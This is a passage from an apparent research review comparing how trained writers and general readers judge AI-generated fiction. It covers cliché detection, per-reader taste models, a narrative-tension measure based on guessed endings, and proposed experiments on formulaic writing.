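The drop from 16.4% to 1.3% is also less informative than it seems. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and none of the human ones, so under prompting its score almost always showed whether a person or a model had written the text. After fine-tuning, it flagged only 3% of the models' excerpts. Human and model excerpts then scored so similarly that there wasn't much of a link left for clichés to explain.

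Paech and colleagues removed about 90% of the listed phrases from Gemma's stories, and an LLM judge's ratings barely changed. This result is compatible with the trained writers' judgments, because the judge may have been insensitive to clichés, or the writers may have been reacting mainly to voice and detail. Either way, the evidence that clichés are the cause is a modest correlation.

Readers can also prefer the writing in an imitation that sounds less like the author. When they compared a fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte with human ones, they judged it closer to his style only 18% of the time, but better written 55% of the time.

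### What general readers preferred

The general readers didn't share the trained writers' dislike of prompted AI. They chose the prompted models' excerpts as better written 57% of the time, and they didn't penalize excerpts that Pangram easily detected. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

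The experts and lay readers also gave different reasons in the written explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected from the experts and 131 lay readers. Lay readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and how particular sentences achieved their effects. One lay reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

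General readers barely agreed with each other on the quality of the prompted models' writing, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. The overall figure of 57% could therefore include people with strong and opposite tastes, as well as people with no clear preference who picked almost at random. It is too simple to conclude that general readers like AI prose.

Trained writers agree with each other more than general readers do, but that doesn't make them right. They learned in similar programs and may share the fashions taught there, such as a dislike of explanation. Their judgments are the better guide for a literary magazine, but someone building a bedtime-story app might reasonably care more about what the general readers thought.

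### Different readers, different measures of quality

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain such conflicts by modeling each reader's taste separately. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, vocabulary (using MTLD), coherence, the development of themes and changes in emotion.

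Their starting point is a weighted sum. If x is a story's score on a feature and w is how much a reader cares about that feature, the reader's overall opinion is

U = Σ w × x, summed over the features.

Two consistent readers can rank the same stories in opposite orders if they weight qualities differently. Suppose one story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for its themes, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who weights readability at 0.8 and themes at 0.2 values the first story at 0.78 and the second at 0.48. A reader with the opposite weights values them at 0.42 and 0.72.

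Because tastes are rarely that simple, Marco and colleagues trained a random forest for each reader, a method that combines many decision trees and allows features to interact. Each forest learned to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped readers with similar results.

Two groups emerged. One was mostly nonexperts, whose preferences depended more on readability and richness of language. The other was mostly experts, whose preferences depended more on themes, rhetorical variety and how the story's emotions developed. This could explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether AI fiction had caught up with human fiction, since those with lay readers tended to favor AI fiction and those with literary experts tended to favor human fiction.

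Vocabulary was more useful for predicting the first group's choices, but this doesn't support counting different words, because the feature weights don't show whether a reader wanted more or less of a feature. Vocabulary could have as much weight for a reader who hated unusual words as for one who loved them.

Some of the contrast between groups of readers may also come from the stories they read. Business students and online workers rated two of the datasets, literature students rated a third, and critics and professional writers rated the other two, so the groups read different stories by different models. In the author-imitation experiments, trained writers and general readers judged the same pairs and still differed clearly, which makes the explanation based on taste more convincing.

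### Tension

None of the 17 features directly measures whether a story's outcome stays uncertain, although that is one reason people keep reading. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, developed a measure of narrative tension called 100-Endings. After each sentence, starting a tenth of the way through, one language model writes 100 guesses at how the story will end. Another compares the guesses with what actually happens. The no-rate is the share of guesses that fail:

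no-rate = number of wrong endings / 100.

Suppose 85 of 100 guesses are wrong when the keeper first sees a ship in trouble, and only 20 are wrong after he finds the captain's confession. The no-rate falls from 0.85 to 0.20 because the confession nearly gives away the ending. The story's overall score is its average no-rate across the whole story.

| Source of stories | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | EQ-Bench rubric score |
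|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The gap is biggest near the end, where most guesses about the models' stories were correct but most guesses about the *New Yorker* stories were still wrong. EQ-Bench's rubric ranked the models higher, but none of its 22 criteria directly covers tension.

Sui and colleagues conclude that the rubric misses something because they find it implausible that a model's first attempt could beat a professionally edited story. Trained writers might well agree. But assuming that the *New Yorker* stories are better doesn't prove that a measure favoring them is right, particularly since general readers sometimes prefer AI prose.

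Five expert annotators rated the tension of six model-written stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the no-rate. With only six stories, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The annotators agreed closely with each other, so a larger test seems worthwhile.

The measure was designed to track plot and should be largely independent of wording. Sui and colleagues report that lexical diversity doesn't affect the no-rate, but they appear to have checked the variety of the guessed endings, not the vocabulary of the stories. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether stories with more varied words have more tension. Researchers could answer that question with little work by calculating MTLD for the same *New Yorker* and model stories and correlating it with the no-rate within each group.

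Another of their experiments shows that a story can change in ways a quality score doesn't detect. Models planned each story in detail before writing it, using the structure of a published story as a guide. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the no-rate in the last fifth of the story rose from 0.137 to 0.340, while the EQ-Bench score rose from 82.0 to 85.0, a change within the margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, late tension also rose significantly, but the rubric scores fell slightly.

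Tension isn't the same as quality either. A story that ends with an unexplained meteor would be hard to predict but unsatisfying, and some good stories have a low no-rate. "The Fellow," a *New Yorker* story by Joy Williams, averaged only 0.403 because it has little plot, though its score kept rising and falling as small revelations changed what seemed likely.

### Separating formula from quality

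To find out whether formula makes writing worse, researchers would have to vary how formulaic the writing is and keep everything else the same. Comparing human stories with model stories doesn't do this, because the two differ in too many other ways. Fine-tuning also changes too many things at once.

To test whether stock phrases make stories worse, skilled editors could take strong and weak stories, some by people and some by models, and make two versions of each. They would insert ten stock phrases in one version and ten fresh phrases of the same length in the same places in the other, leaving plot and characters unchanged. Because both versions contain insertions, readers couldn't prefer one merely for being unedited. If stock phrases make stories worse, readers should prefer the version with fresh phrases for both strong and weak stories. Comparing the size of that preference with the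 gap between strong and weak stories would show how much the phrases matter.

The editors should also take stories that use refrains or other deliberate repetition and make a second version of each, replacing the repeated words with synonyms. If readers prefer the originals despite their lower distinct-n, a single penalty for repetition is the wrong measure.

Sameness across stories needs a separate experiment. Researchers could assemble sets of ten stories that readers had rated equally when reading each one alone. Every set would end with the same story. In some sets, the first nine stories would share its plot, and in others they would have nine different plots. If people rate the last story lower after nine similar ones, sameness has harmed a single reader's experience, and the difference in ratings shows by how much. Placing that story first for some readers would show how much of any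 drop comes from fatigue.

Both experiments should include trained writers and general readers, and should record how much model fiction each person has already read. Small preferences take many votes to detect. Researchers would need about 780 independent votes in each group of readers for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level, or about 200 if the preference were 60% to 40%. Several votes from the same person, or about the same story, aren't fully independent, so more votes would be needed in practice.
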